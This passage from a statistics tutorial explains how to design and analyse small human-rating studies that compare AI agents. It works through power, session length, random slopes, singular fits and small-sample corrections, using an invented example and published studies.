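*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such assumptions. It resampled existing sets of human ratings to simulate comparisons between a good model and a slightly worse one, with and without keeping track of which ratings came from the same people. In one data set, people had rated comments for toxicity in batches of 20. The simulated comparison needed 500 ratings to show a significant difference in accuracy when it ignored the batches, and 2,500 when it kept each batch with its own raters.

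### When longer sessions pay

Extra turns are worth collecting when ratings are noisy and people agree about the agents. Suppose the slope standard deviation in the invented study were 0.2 instead of 0.5, so that almost everyone preferred B to some degree. The half-width for eight participants would then fall from 0.31 with 30 turns per agent to 0.25 with 60. Sixteen participants with 15 turns per agent would give about the same half-width with half as many ratings.

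*Power, Dominance, and Constraint* (2018) argues that trial-to-trial noise is commonly the limiting factor in cognitive psychology. Adding people always raises power more than adding trials, but in such cases having fewer people loses little power. The argument relies on dominance, meaning that everyone's true effect has the same sign. For example, everyone probably names the colour of a word faster when the word matches the colour. If no one's effect is negative and the average effect is small, people's effects cannot differ by much.

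Dominance is plausible if agent B is agent A with a bug removed, but much less so if one agent is terse and the other chatty, since some people will prefer each style. In the invented study, about one person in five prefers A, so dominance fails.

In *Power Contours*, Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues (2020) repeatedly took random subsets of people and trials from existing experiments in eight areas of psychology and neuroscience. They used these subsets to draw power contours, which are lines on a chart of participants against trials that join all the designs with the same power. In every area, the variance within participants exceeded the variance between them, so extra trials could replace some participants.

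The number of participants that extra trials could replace varied a great deal. In a gambling task where people choose between decks of cards, going from five trials to 40 cut the number of participants needed from 400 to 200, but going from 40 to 100 barely reduced it further. In one type of brain-scanning experiment, by contrast, extra trials helped across the whole range the data covered, and samples of anywhere from 20 to 600 people could reach 80% power.

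A study with few participants can have high power if each completes many trials and the average effect is large compared with how much it varies between people. In one of their results, from an experiment on attention, a design with eight people and more than 50 trials had high power, as did one with more than 20 people and fewer than ten trials. The average effect in that experiment was 51 milliseconds, larger than its standard deviation of 41 between people. In the invented study, the average difference of 0.40 is smaller than its standard deviation of 0.5. With eight participants and unlimited trials, power would be about 85% in the attention experiment and only about 50% in the invented study.

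Miller's results were less favourable to long sessions. He drew simulated studies from eight large sets of reaction times, always using each person's first trials, and compared designs with the same total number of trials. Power was clearly higher with many people and few trials each for 14 of 19 effects, about the same for four, and higher with fewer people and more trials each for one. The gap in power could be large. With a deliberately strict significance threshold, simulated studies with ten people and 20 trials per condition detected the difference between words and non-words 11.5% of the time, compared with 57.8% for those with 20 people and ten trials per condition.

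Part of the explanation is practice, which the variance formula leaves out. The gap between words and non-words shrank by about half over the first 100 trials, so the average gap was smaller in long sessions. The only effect that favoured long sessions was a small gain from repeating the previous response, which hardly appeared before 100 trials per condition. When Miller reversed the trial order for the word effect, so that the effect grew with practice, most of the advantage of having more people disappeared.

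If agent B's main strength is remembering earlier instructions, a five-turn session will barely reveal it, and adding participants won't make up for that. The minimum session length should depend on what the agents are meant to do. The variance formula can then help decide whether to make sessions longer.

*Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a larger study, tested how many judgements are needed to rank systems that read text aloud in Indian languages. With five systems, the ranking became stable at about 200 raters. Adding more sentences for those 200 raters made the scores more precise but did little more to stabilise the ranking.

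### The best split for a given budget

The table of half-widths counts every turn as equally expensive, but a new participant usually costs more than another turn from someone already seated at the computer. Let *c* be the fixed cost of a participant, such as recruitment and briefing, and *t* the cost of one rated turn. A participant who has *m* turns with each of two agents then costs *c* + 2*mt*. For a fixed budget, the number of participants is inversely proportional to that cost, so the variance of the estimated difference is proportional to

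(τ² + 2σ²/*m*) × (*c* + 2*mt*).

Multiplying out leaves only two terms that depend on *m*. One, 2*mt*τ², grows with longer sessions, and the other, 2σ²*c*/*m*, shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

*m* = (σ/τ) × √(*c*/*t*).

In the invented study, σ/τ is 1.2/0.5 = 2.4. If recruiting and briefing a participant costs $50 and each turn costs $2, the best number of turns per agent is 2.4 × √(50/2) = 12. The original design, with eight participants and 30 turns per agent, costs $1,360. For $1,372, the researchers could have 14 participants with 12 turns per agent, which would reduce the half-width from 0.49 to 0.40.

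The exact number of turns is not critical. Eighteen participants with six turns per agent would cost $1,332 and give a half-width of 0.42, almost as good as the optimum. Thirty turns would be best only if recruiting a participant cost as much as 156 turns, which may be realistic for surgeons but not for online panel members. The formula also ignores the *t* multiplier, so with very few participants it gives session lengths that are slightly too long.

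Online participants usually receive a fixed hourly rate, as Miller points out, so the total number of trials determines the cost. When *c* is close to zero, the formula's optimum is as many people as possible, with as few turns each as possible. In evaluations of agents, *c* is seldom that low, because every new participant needs time to learn the task.

### Estimating power by simulation

An analyst can calculate power directly for a balanced comparison of two agents. Simulation is easier when participants drop out, tasks repeat or ratings use a seven-point scale. The analyst writes a program that generates data for a hypothetical study, analyses the data and repeats the process many times.

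For the invented study, the program would draw eight random intercepts with variance 0.64 and eight random slopes with variance 0.25, combine them with the average difference of 0.40, and add fresh noise to each of the 480 turns. It would then fit the planned mixed model and record whether the difference is significant. Over a few thousand repetitions, about 38% of the results would be significant, so the study is more likely to miss a true difference of 0.40 than to detect it. Sixteen participants with 15 turns per agent would raise the power to about 61%. Reaching 80% power with 30 turns per agent would take about 19 participants.

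The same program can check the analysis. If the analyst sets the true difference to zero, about 5% of the simulated studies should still give a significant result. A much higher proportion means that the model is wrong, perhaps because it lacks the random slope, and that its apparently high power can't be trusted.

A simulated power estimate has its own uncertainty, which depends on the number of repetitions. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) reports this uncertainty. The study defined power as the chance of recovering the correct ranking and set a target of 0.90. With 60 participants, 300 repetitions gave an estimate of 0.870, with a 95% interval from 0.830 to 0.907. With 80 participants, the estimate was 0.920, so the researchers set 80 as the minimum and recruited 106.

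That interval covers only the randomness of the simulation. The assumed variances are usually a bigger problem, especially the slope variance, which a small pilot study estimates poorly. Suppose a pilot has five participants and 30 turns per agent. The sample variance of the five differences has four degrees of freedom, so if the true variance is 0.346, the sample variance would fall between 0.04 and 0.96 in 95% of such pilots. After subtracting 0.096 for noise, the estimated slope variance could be anywhere from zero to 0.87. About one pilot in nine would give exactly zero, and about six in ten would give less than the true 0.25.

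Researchers who relied on the pilot's estimate might plan for as few as five participants or as many as 50, when about 19 are needed. Longer pilot sessions would hardly help, because the uncertainty comes from having only five people. The pilot does estimate the residual variance well, with 5 × 2 × 29 = 290 degrees of freedom.

Taking a slope variance from another study is also risky. Baker and colleagues expect power calculations based on their own published estimates to be "highly inaccurate" for other studies, even those with similar methods. They suggest comparing power across a range of plausible variances. With 30 turns per agent, the invented study would need about 12 participants if the slope standard deviation were 0.3, and about 31 if it were 0.7.

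Researchers can also gain power without more people or turns, as Cole, Abitante and colleagues (2025) emphasise. Clearer rating instructions, for instance, may reduce the residual variance, but even noise-free ratings would increase the invented study's power no more than unlimited turns would. Recruiting people with similar tastes would reduce the slope variance, but Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2016) warn in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* that the results would then apply only to people like those selected.

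### Few tasks limit precision too

Tasks can set a second lower limit on the variance. If all participants give both agents the same few prompts, agent B may win because those prompts happen to suit it, and adding participants does not average out that advantage. Psychologists know this problem from a 1973 paper by Herbert Clark, who argued that the words in a language experiment are a sample, just as the participants are. Judd and colleagues cite Clark in warning that analyses that ignore this can produce far too many false positives.

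Suppose that *K* tasks are shared, and that each participant does every task once with each agent. If the difference between the agents varies across tasks with variance ω², the variance of the estimated difference becomes

τ²/*J* + ω²/*K* + 2σ²/(*JK*).

People and tasks now play the same part. More participants shrink the first and last terms but leave ω²/*K* untouched.

If tasks in the invented study differ as much as people do, so that ω is also 0.5, the standard error with 30 shared tasks rises only from 0.21 to 0.23. With six tasks, each repeated five times, the standard error would be 0.29, and no number of participants could bring it below 0.20. That is barely better than the 0.21 that eight participants give when tasks do not differ.

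Judd and colleagues show how low this ceiling can be. In one of their examples, the effect is of medium size (half a standard deviation) and each condition has its own set of items, as if agent A were tested on some prompts and agent B on others. With eight items in total accounting for 30% of the variance, their formula implies that power never exceeds about 20%, even with thousands of participants. Giving both agents the same prompts helps considerably, because a prompt's general difficulty then cancels out of the comparison.

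Researchers tend to use too few items. Judd and colleagues mention a meta-analysis of one field in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 items for them to judge. As a rule of thumb, they recommend enlarging whichever sample is smaller, provided that people and items vary about equally. By this rule, a study with eight participants and 30 tasks should add participants first.

Participants can also bring their own tasks and try each one with both agents. Eight people with 30 tasks each supply 240 different tasks, and every new participant adds 30 more. The task term then shrinks as the number of participants grows, so it no longer sets a separate floor. But a participant's preference between the agents becomes harder to distinguish from the kind of work they do.

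Repeating the study with new people but the same prompts would not remove the error that comes from which prompts happened to be chosen. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* therefore recommends sampling new stimuli as well, and often more of them than the original study used.

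## Which random effects should the model contain?

The precision calculations so far assume that the model includes a random slope, which lets each participant have their own B-minus-A difference. Many published analyses leave it out and give each participant only a random intercept, which can make an inconclusive result look conclusive in a small study.

### A random intercept alone

With or without the random slope, the model estimates the difference in the invented study as 0.40. The uncertainty is very different.

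| | With random slope | Random intercept only |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Degrees of freedom | 7 | 471 |
| 95% interval | −0.09 to 0.89 | 0.18 to 0.62 |
| p-value | 0.10 | below 0.001 |

The intercept-only model allows some participants to be stricter than others, but it assumes that the true difference between the agents is the same for all eight. It therefore treats their disagreement about the agents as residual noise. This is hard to see in the output, because the residual variance rises only from 1.44 to 1.50. The model then averages the noise over 240 turns per agent, as if each person's opinion of B varied independently from turn to turn.

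Suppose that the two agents are equally good on average, but that people's preferences vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. The intercept-only model would produce a significant difference in about 29% of such studies, instead of the nominal 5%. The rate rises with session length, from about 9% with five turns per agent to 42% with 60, because the reported standard error keeps shrinking while the true one cannot fall below 0.18 without more participants. Recruiting more people does not lower the rate, which stays near 29% with 16 participants or with 80, because the true and reported standard errors shrink in proportion.

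Murphy, Weaver and Hendricks (2022), in *Accessible analysis of longitudinal data with linear mixed effects models*, found the same pattern in simulated studies of growing mice. When growth rates varied between mice, leaving out the random slope severely inflated the false positive rate at every sample size they tried. Including an unnecessary slope made the test slightly too conservative in small samples, but less so as the samples grew.

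At least one published paper has been retracted because of this error. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* describes a 2015 article in which Fisher and colleagues reported that women's hormone levels were linked to their preferences for make-up on pictures of faces. They later retracted it solely because they had used a random-intercept model, and a more complex model seriously changed the significance of the main result.

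Large studies often reach the same conclusions even when they mistakenly omit a random slope. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, asked 128 people to rate charts that explain a machine-learning model's decisions, with and without a text written by a language model. The text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale. Their preregistered model had no random slope, so they refitted it with one. The slopes had standard deviations of 0.49 for understanding and 0.39 for trust. The intervals widened to match those of paired t-tests, and the conclusions stayed the same.

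With eight participants and the same effect and variances, the result for understanding would have been significant only in the model without the random slope. The *t* value would be about 2.1 without the slope and about 1.5 with it.

Not every predictor needs a random slope. The preregistered models in *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries in online shopping, have random intercepts for participants and products, which the paper describes as accounting for the repeated measurements. A random intercept for participants is enough for a predictor that never changes within a participant, such as age, or the choice of agent if each person used only one. A predictor that does change within a participant also needs a random slope, unless everyone responds to it in the same way.

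People rarely benefit equally from AI assistance. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) estimated how much AI assistance improves each user's performance. The estimates differed between users even though the priors pulled them towards the same value.

### Is the simpler model "more conservative"?

Omitting a needed random slope narrows the intervals, yet *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* calls its lack of random slopes "a deliberate, more conservative specification". Each of the 100 participating clinicians gave only about five ratings per condition, so any one clinician's preference is hard to measure, but the model could still have estimated how much preferences vary across clinicians.

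We can use the published numbers to check how much the omission could matter. Vignettes written from a full psychological model of the patient scored 1.09 points higher for clarity on the three-point scale than those written from demographic details alone, with a standard error of 0.032 and an interval from 1.02 to 1.15. If the difference varied between clinicians with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error would be about 0.06 and the interval would run from 0.97 to 1.20.

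The conclusion still holds because the effect is very large and there were 100 clinicians. On a scale from 1 to 3, no clinician's difference can exceed two points in either direction, so the standard deviation of the differences cannot exceed about 1.7. Even at that maximum, the average difference would be more than six standard errors from zero. With eight clinicians and a slope standard deviation of 0.5, the model would have given a standard error of 0.11 instead of the correct 0.21.

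### The maximal model and its critics

Researchers have disputed how many random effects to include since 2013, when Barr, Levy, Scheepers and Tily told psycholinguists to "keep it maximal". *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* (Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues, 2015) paraphrases the advice as including random intercepts for participants and items, a random slope for every effect that varies within them and, ideally, all the correlations between these terms. Under this advice, researchers should simplify the model only if the software fails to find a solution.

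The advice rested on simulated experiments. Eager and Roy (2017) describe the set-up in *Mixed Effects Models are Sometimes Terrible*. Each experiment had 24 participants, 12 or 24 items, one comparison between two conditions and at most 5% missing data. The intercept and slope variances ranged from 0 to 3. Maximal models kept false positives under control in these experiments. Barr and colleagues noticed that such models lose some power when the true slopes are zero, but considered the loss negligible.

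In *Parsimonious Mixed Models*, Bates, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) objected that maximal models are often too complex for the data. Their main example is an experiment in which 56 people responded to 32 items under eight combinations of conditions. The maximal model needs 36 variances and correlations for participants and another 36 for items. The software found a solution after 39,004 iterations, and no estimate looked odd, but the eight random effects for participants varied in only four independent directions, and those for items in five. The data did not support the rest of the structure.

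Bates and colleagues then removed terms step by step until the model had random intercepts for participants and items, one random slope for items, and the correlation between that slope and the item intercept. This model led to the same conclusions about the experimental conditions as the maximal model. They warn that a removed term may still have nonzero variance, since removing it shows only that the data give too little evidence of that variance.

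Matuschek and colleagues measured the loss of statistical power. They simulated an experiment in which 50 people respond to 20 items under two conditions, with a true difference between conditions of either zero or 25 milliseconds. The results below are from 10,000 simulations without any true random slopes.

| Model | False positives | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal | 3.0% | 36% |
| Slopes, but no correlations | 3.3% | 38% |
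| Random intercepts only | 5.1% | 46% |

They also tried using the data to select the random effects. Starting from the maximal model, they removed terms one at a time as long as the fit did not become significantly worse. They set the significance threshold at 0.2 instead of 0.05 to avoid removing terms too readily. When the true slopes had standard deviations of up to about 40 milliseconds, the selected model had clearly more power than the maximal one. Its false positive rate was somewhat above 5%, but not much higher than the maximal model's worst rate. With 30 people and 10 items, selection brought a larger relative gain in power.

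### What carries over to eight participants

An unnecessary slope also reduces power in a small study. If all eight participants in the invented study had exactly the same preference, a true difference of 0.40 would be significant about 95% of the time with an intercept-only model and about 88% of the time with a test on seven degrees of freedom. This loss of power is modest compared with the 29% false-positive rate that including the slope avoids.

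The case for dropping small slopes applies less well to the invented study, because its slopes are not small. In the 50-person simulation, noise alone gives one person's difference between conditions a standard deviation of about 95 milliseconds, so the slopes were less than half as large as the noise where selection helped most clearly. In the invented study, the noise in one person's difference is 0.31 and the slope standard deviation is 0.5, which is 1.6 times as large. Even the largest slopes Matuschek and colleagues simulated, at 120 milliseconds, were only 1.3 times as large as the noise.

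Their test of the main effect also works poorly in small studies, because it compares likelihoods using a chi-squared distribution, which is accurate only in large samples. With 30 people and 10 items, even the maximal model gave too many false positives over much of the range. In the invented study, the same test would give about 8% false positives with the correct random effects.

The complaint that the maximal model is too complex hardly applies to a comparison of two agents, because the maximal structure for participants has just three parameters (an intercept variance, a slope variance and a correlation). Only the correlation is a good candidate for removal, since data from eight people provide very little information about it. Even if leniency and preference were unrelated, the correlation across eight people would be above 0.5 or below −0.5 about one time in five. With balanced data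 and the agents coded as −1/2 and +1/2, removing the correlation does not change the standard error of the agent effect.

In a small study of two agents, researchers should choose the random effects based on the study design, before they see the data. The model needs a random intercept and a random slope for participants. If all participants share the same tasks and the conclusion is meant to apply to other tasks, the model also needs a random intercept and a random slope for tasks.

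### When the software estimates a variance as zero

Even this model sometimes gives a singular fit, usually because the eight observed differences vary less than we would expect from noise alone, so the estimated slope variance is zero.

A zero estimate of the slope standard deviation is weak evidence that people agree. When the true value is 0.5, as in the invented study, the estimate is still zero in about 4% of studies with 30 turns per agent and about a third of studies with five. Longer sessions make a false zero less common because they reduce the noise that can hide real differences between people. Having fewer participants makes it more common, and with four participants and 30 turns per agent, the proportion rises to about 16%. If everyone did agree, the estimate would be exactly zero only about 57% of the time, and positive otherwise.

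When the estimated slope variance is zero, the fitted model is the same as the intercept-only model, even though the analyst correctly included a random slope. The standard error is again about 0.11. Among invented studies with a singular fit and no true average difference, about 30% would wrongly show a significant result.

A paired t-test on the participants' differences avoids this problem in a balanced comparison of two agents. It uses the observed spread of those differences without subtracting an estimate of the noise, so its false positive rate stays at 5% whether or not the mixed model is singular.

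An estimate of zero variation between participants is stronger evidence that they differ little when there are many of them, and eight are too few to support that conclusion. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), 240 people each judged 16 property listings with advice from an AI system. The model estimated the standard deviation of the participant intercepts as 0.0004, which is practically zero. The researchers kept the term because they had preregistered it, and removing it left every fixed-effect estimate unchanged to four decimal places. The raw data also suggest that participants differed little. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.115, about what chance alone would produce with 16 judgements each if a typical person were right 70% of the time.

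A model fails to converge when the software cannot confirm that it has found the best solution, which is a different problem from a singular fit. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models over several sessions, included a random slope for session only "where the model converged". Whether a model converges depends partly on the algorithm used to fit it. Murphy and colleagues fitted one complex model to data on real mice with seven algorithms. Three gave warnings, and the other four agreed on the estimates.

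Eager and Roy tested whether a failure to converge means that the model has too many random effects. They simulated data in which every random effect in the model truly varied. Few fits failed to converge when the data were nearly balanced, but many more failed with 30 to 60 people and very unequal numbers of observations per condition. An analyst who dropped slopes until the warnings stopped would often have dropped slopes that truly varied. It is better to try another fitting algorithm first.

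Bayesian models, which combine the data with prior assumptions about the variances, removed almost all of the failures, but they do not supply information that the data lack. Bates and colleagues point out that a model too complex for the data is still too complex under Bayesian estimation with vague priors. With eight participants, the prior strongly influences the estimated slope variance.

### Simulations with two to eight groups

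Most of this research involves dozens of people. In *Fixed or random?*, Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022) studied two to eight groups, the range that matters here. They were responding to rules of thumb about how many groups a random effect needs, which vary from five in ecology to 50 in sociology, and they knew of no systematic study behind any of them.

The simulated data describe how plant height depends on temperature on several mountains. The mountains correspond to participants and the plants to turns, with an average of 200 plants per mountain. Temperature has the same effect on every mountain in one scenario, while in the other its effect varies between mountains with a variance of 0.01 or 0.25. Each case has 5,000 data sets.

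When the effect was the same on every mountain, the choice of model made little difference, except that an unnecessary random slope reduced power somewhat. When the effect varied between mountains, a model without any term for mountains had a false-positive rate of about 20% with the smaller variance and about 80% with the larger one. Models with only a random intercept also gave too many false positives. With 200 plants per mountain, there was so little noise that almost any chance difference among a few mountains looked like a general effect.

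The correct mixed model, with an intercept and a slope for each mountain, did much better, but its results depended on whether the fit was singular. With the smaller variance, non-singular fits gave false positives in 1% of cases for two mountains and about 3% for eight. Singular fits gave false positives in about 10% of cases, regardless of the number of mountains. REML produced fewer singular fits than ordinary maximum likelihood.

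Oberpriller and colleagues recommend starting with the mixed model however few groups there are. If the fit is singular, they advise removing the correlation between intercept and slope. If it is still singular, they advise switching to a fixed-effects model, which gives each group its own intercept and slope as ordinary coefficients and then averages the slopes. Such models had false-positive rates between 0% and 1% in their comparison. They also recommend at least eight groups, because the false-positive rate hardly changed beyond that number.

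Oberpriller and colleagues calculated the uncertainty of the average slope with a resampling method that used the estimated slopes of the separate mountains. Ordinary software does not do this. If an analyst gives each of the eight participants a separate B-minus-A difference and asks a standard program for their average, the standard error is again 0.11. That figure reflects how precisely the study measured these eight people, but not how much other people might differ from them. The fixed-effects model solves the problem only if the standard error also reflects the spread between participants, as it does in the paired t-test.

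The recommendation also assumes that the analyst knows in advance whether a slope belongs in the model. The simulations cover one kind of design, and the 10% figure does not apply to singular fits in general. It matches the invented study with five turns per agent, but with 30 turns the rate is about 30%, because real preferences are then much larger than the noise.

### Testing whether the slope is needed

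Some analysts fit a random slope, test whether its variance differs significantly from zero, and remove the slope if it does not. With few participants, a nonsignificant result may only mean that the test had little power to detect the variance.

*When One Size Does Not Fit All* (Vindras, Desmurget and Baraduc, 2012) simulated this procedure for many combinations of participants, conditions and repetitions. With few people and small individual differences, the test detected the slope variance less than 10% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time with two conditions, a study typically needed at least 50 people and enough repetitions that real differences made up half of the observed variance.

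Testing the random slope and removing it when the test was not significant led to false positives in up to 13% of all simulated studies. The model without the slope, used on its own, had false-positive rates of up to 40%, regardless of the number of people. Keeping the false-positive rate of this two-step procedure strictly at 5% would take about 200 people in a design with two conditions.

These simulations relied on confidence intervals for the variance, which the software often failed to produce with few participants. An F-test on balanced data is more sensitive. In the invented study, the test compares the participant-by-agent mean square (5.19) with the residual mean square (1.44), and it would detect the slope variance in about 79% of studies like this one. That falls to 53% with four participants, and to about 17% with eight participants and five turns per agent.

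Even with the better test, the analyst would remove a real slope in the other 21% of studies and then face a false-positive rate of about 30%. The rate across all studies would be about 8%. Raising the threshold for keeping the slope to 0.2, as Matuschek and colleagues did, would lower it to 6% or 7%. Always keeping the slope and using the paired t-test gives 5% and requires no decision.

The slope variance can also be a finding in itself. Vindras and two colleagues propose a test for effects that vary in direction from person to person. In an experiment by two of the three, ten people reached for targets without seeing their hand. Four consistently reached too far and two consistently stopped short, so the average error was not significant, although all six made significant errors individually. The test checks whether the individual p-values are smaller than expected by chance. For two agents,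 it would show whether the choice of agent matters to at least some users, not which agent is better on average.

### Three or more agents

With two agents, participants can disagree only about the difference between them. With four agents there are six pairwise differences, and participants may disagree much more about some than about others.

The simplest suitable model has one variance for participants and one for the participant-by-agent interaction, as in repeated-measures ANOVA. It assumes that people disagree equally about every pair of agents. The alternative is a full covariance matrix, with a variance for each agent and a covariance for each pair. For *k* agents, this matrix has *k*(*k* + 1)/2 parameters, or 3 for two agents, 10 for four and 21 for six.

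A model cannot estimate ten such parameters well from eight participants, and singular fits become common. They also become harder to spot because, according to Bates and colleagues, a singular covariance matrix for three or more random effects often contains no zero variance and no correlation of plus or minus one. Their function `rePCA` checks for singularity by counting the independent directions in which the random effects vary.

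The simpler model also has more degrees of freedom because it pools the disagreement over all agents. With eight participants and four agents it has 7 × 3 = 21, compared with seven for a single pair of agents, which lowers the multiplier for a 95% interval from 2.36 to 2.08. The lower multiplier is justified only if the assumption of equal disagreement is roughly true.

Suppose agents A and B are two versions of a terse assistant, and C and D are two versions of a chatty one. Participants care a lot about style and little about version. With eight participants and 30 turns per agent, the standard errors might be as follows.

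| Comparison | Standard deviation of participants' differences | Correct standard error | Standard error with one shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (same style) | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| A and C (different style) | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.26 |

The shared variance doubles the standard error for A and B, so the study could easily miss a real improvement from one version to the next. The standard error for A and C is too small, so about one comparison in ten would be significant by chance.

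In the simulations of *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli*, structures that were too simple or too complex gave unreliable p-values. An extension of the ANOVA structure, with one variance for each interaction between participants or stimuli and the experimental conditions, was the most reliable over a broad range of designs. A single variance shared across agents is therefore a sensible default when the agents are not obviously related.

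When the agents fall into families, the analyst can add a random slope for the feature that divides them, coding terse agents as −1/2 and chatty ones as +1/2. This adds one parameter to the simple model, whereas a full covariance matrix would add eight. If only one comparison matters, such as the new version against the old, fitting the two-agent model to those two agents alone is even safer, though it leaves the analyst with seven degrees of freedom.

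## How should p-values and intervals be calculated with few participants?

With the right random effects, the model estimates the difference between the agents in the invented study as 0.40, with a standard error of 0.21, which puts the estimate 1.92 standard errors from zero. The last step is to calculate a p-value and an interval from the estimate and its standard error. With eight participants, whether the result looks significant can depend on the method used.

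### Why the normal distribution gives the wrong answer

A z-test compares the ratio with a normal distribution, which treats the standard error as known exactly, but here it is estimated from only eight differences. Sometimes eight people agree more than people usually do, which makes the standard error too small and the ratio too large. The t distribution has wider tails to allow for this, especially when there are few degrees of freedom, and longer sessions do not add degrees of freedom.

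The invented study has a p-value of 0.054 and a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.81 when they are calculated from the normal distribution. The t distribution with seven degrees of freedom gives a p-value of 0.10 and an interval from −0.09 to 0.89. If the two agents were equally good, a z-test would find a significant difference in about 9% of studies with eight participants and about 14% of studies with four. Some analysts call a result significant when the estimate is more than twice its standard error, but with eight participants that rule gives 8.6% false positives.

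*lmerTest Package* (Kuznetsova, Brockhoff and Christensen, 2017) explains that lme4 gives t statistics without p-values because the exact distribution of these statistics is generally unknown when there is no true effect. The add-on package *lmerTest* supplies p-values using the Satterthwaite correction and also offers the Kenward-Roger correction. *Small Sample Methods for Multilevel Modeling* (McNeish, 2017) notes that Stata and Mplus report z-tests, which are generally not appropriate for small samples.

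The Python package statsmodels also gives z statistics for mixed models, as in the results Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026) report in *Sensing What Surveys Miss*. They built a system that uses skin conductance and mouse movements to guess when a survey respondent needs help, then offers an explanation from a language model. Thirty-two people used three versions, which offered help at well-judged, badly judged or random moments. The mixed models had a random intercept for each participant.

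People rated the system 0.344 points less benevolent on a five-point scale when help came at random moments than when it was well timed. The reported z is −1.974 and the p-value is 0.048. A t-test with 62 degrees of freedom (31 × 2, for 32 people and three conditions) gives a p-value of 0.053, and the interval then just includes zero. The other 11 comparisons in the main results table remain significant, so using the normal distribution makes little difference with 32 people. With eight people, the same test statistic would have a p-value of about 0.07.

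Likelihood-ratio tests, which compare how well the model fits with and without the agent effect, also give too many false positives in small samples. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* simulated medical trials that assign whole groups of patients, called clusters, to one treatment. Clusters correspond to participants here, and patients correspond to turns. Even with 40 clusters of 50 patients each, the likelihood-ratio test gave noticeably too many false positives once the ICC exceeded 0.1. The invented study has an ICC of 0.33 and only eight participants.

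### The Satterthwaite and Kenward-Roger corrections

Satterthwaite's method leaves the standard error unchanged and estimates its degrees of freedom. It estimates how uncertain the squared standard error is, then finds the number of degrees of freedom that would produce that much uncertainty.

In the invented study, the squared standard error is proportional to the participant-by-agent mean square alone, which has seven degrees of freedom. Satterthwaite's method therefore gives exactly seven degrees of freedom, and the result is the same as a paired t-test on the eight differences.

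The approximation becomes useful when several sources of variation contribute. Suppose that all eight participants do the same 30 tasks once with each agent, and that the difference between the agents also varies across tasks with a standard deviation of 0.5. The squared standard error is then proportional to

M₁ + M₂ − M₃,

where the three terms are mean squares.

| Mean square | Value | Degrees of freedom |
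|---|---|---|
| M₁, participant by agent | 5.19 | 7 |
| M₂, task by agent | 2.44 | 29 |
| M₃, residual | 1.44 | 406 |

Satterthwaite's formula divides the square of the combination by the sum of the squared terms, each over its own degrees of freedom:

(5.19 + 2.44 − 1.44)² / (5.19²/7 + 2.44²/29 + 1.44²/406) = 38.3 / 4.06 = 9.4.

The result is slightly above seven because part of the uncertainty now comes from the 30 tasks. The multiplier for the interval falls from 2.36 to 2.25, but the standard error rises from 0.21 to 0.23, so the interval's half-width increases slightly, from 0.49 to 0.51.

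The Kenward-Roger method adjusts both the standard error and the degrees of freedom. When participants have unequal numbers of turns, their weights in the model depend on the estimated slope variance. The ordinary standard error is calculated as if these weights were known, so the Kenward-Roger method adds an allowance for their uncertainty. With balanced data, all participants have the same weight whatever the slope variance is, so the standard error needs no adjustment, and both corrections agree with the paired t-test for the invented study.

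This agreement fails when the fit is singular. *Unnecessary reliance on multilevel modelling to analyse nested data in neuroscience* found in simulations that t-tests from a REML model and tests on each group's average gave identical results, except when the model had a singular fit or failed to converge. After a singular fit, neither correction fixes the standard error, which is only about 0.11 in the invented study. Even with the right multiplier of 2.36, the interval's half-width would be 0.26 instead of 0.49. *Notes on correctness of p-values when analyzing experiments using SAS and R* also found balanced examples in which the software's approximate tests differed from the exact F-test, because the tests used different variance estimates and degrees of freedom.

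Some programs count degrees of freedom by a fixed rule instead of estimating them. McNeish's tutorial applies one such rule, "containment", to 84 people in 14 groups. A predictor without a random effect gets 69 degrees of freedom, while the intercept, which varies between groups, gets 11. The rule depends on the analyst specifying the random effects correctly.

### How well the corrections work

*Small Sample Methods for Multilevel Modeling* reports that earlier simulations generally favour REML with the Kenward-Roger correction for small samples. A Portland State University handout, citing McNeish, says the correction helps most with fewer than 25 groups, and recommends t-tests over z-tests with fewer than about 120.

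Omitting a correction leads to more false positives, as *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials* shows in simulated trials. With six clusters, uncorrected mixed models gave false positives in 8.4% of trials with small clusters and 8.6% of those with large ones, so larger clusters did not help. With 70 clusters, the rate was still about 5.5%. The paper lists mixed models with Satterthwaite's correction among the methods suitable for few clusters.

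The two corrections were indistinguishable in the simulations of *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, but they can differ sharply in more complicated designs. *Inference for the treatment effect in staircase designs with continuous outcomes* (2025) studied trials in which clusters switch to a new treatment at different times. With four clusters and a simple model, both corrections improved the intervals, but the intervals still contained the true effect less than 95% of the time. When the model included an additional variance for time periods and there were ten or fewer clusters, the Kenward-Roger correction reduced the false-positive rate almost to zero, which left the study with too little power.

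Unequal numbers of turns per participant cause further problems. *Methods for dealing with unequal cluster sizes in cluster randomized trials* describes simulations by Johnson and colleagues with between 2 and 16 clusters per treatment. With at least six clusters per treatment, analysing one average per cluster, weighted by its estimated precision, controlled false positives best. The Kenward-Roger method performed well with at least 14 clusters per treatment, provided that the software allowed negative variance estimates. Johnson and colleagues also found that the best choice of method varied between settings.

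These trials give each cluster one treatment, so their results don't apply exactly to a study in which everyone uses both agents. But they do suggest a simple check: an analyst can compute one B-minus-A difference per participant, run a paired t-test, and compare the result with the mixed model's. If the two disagree even though everyone has a similar number of turns, the cause is usually a missing random slope, a singular fit, or the use of a normal distribution instead of a t distribution.

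### Cluster-robust standard errors

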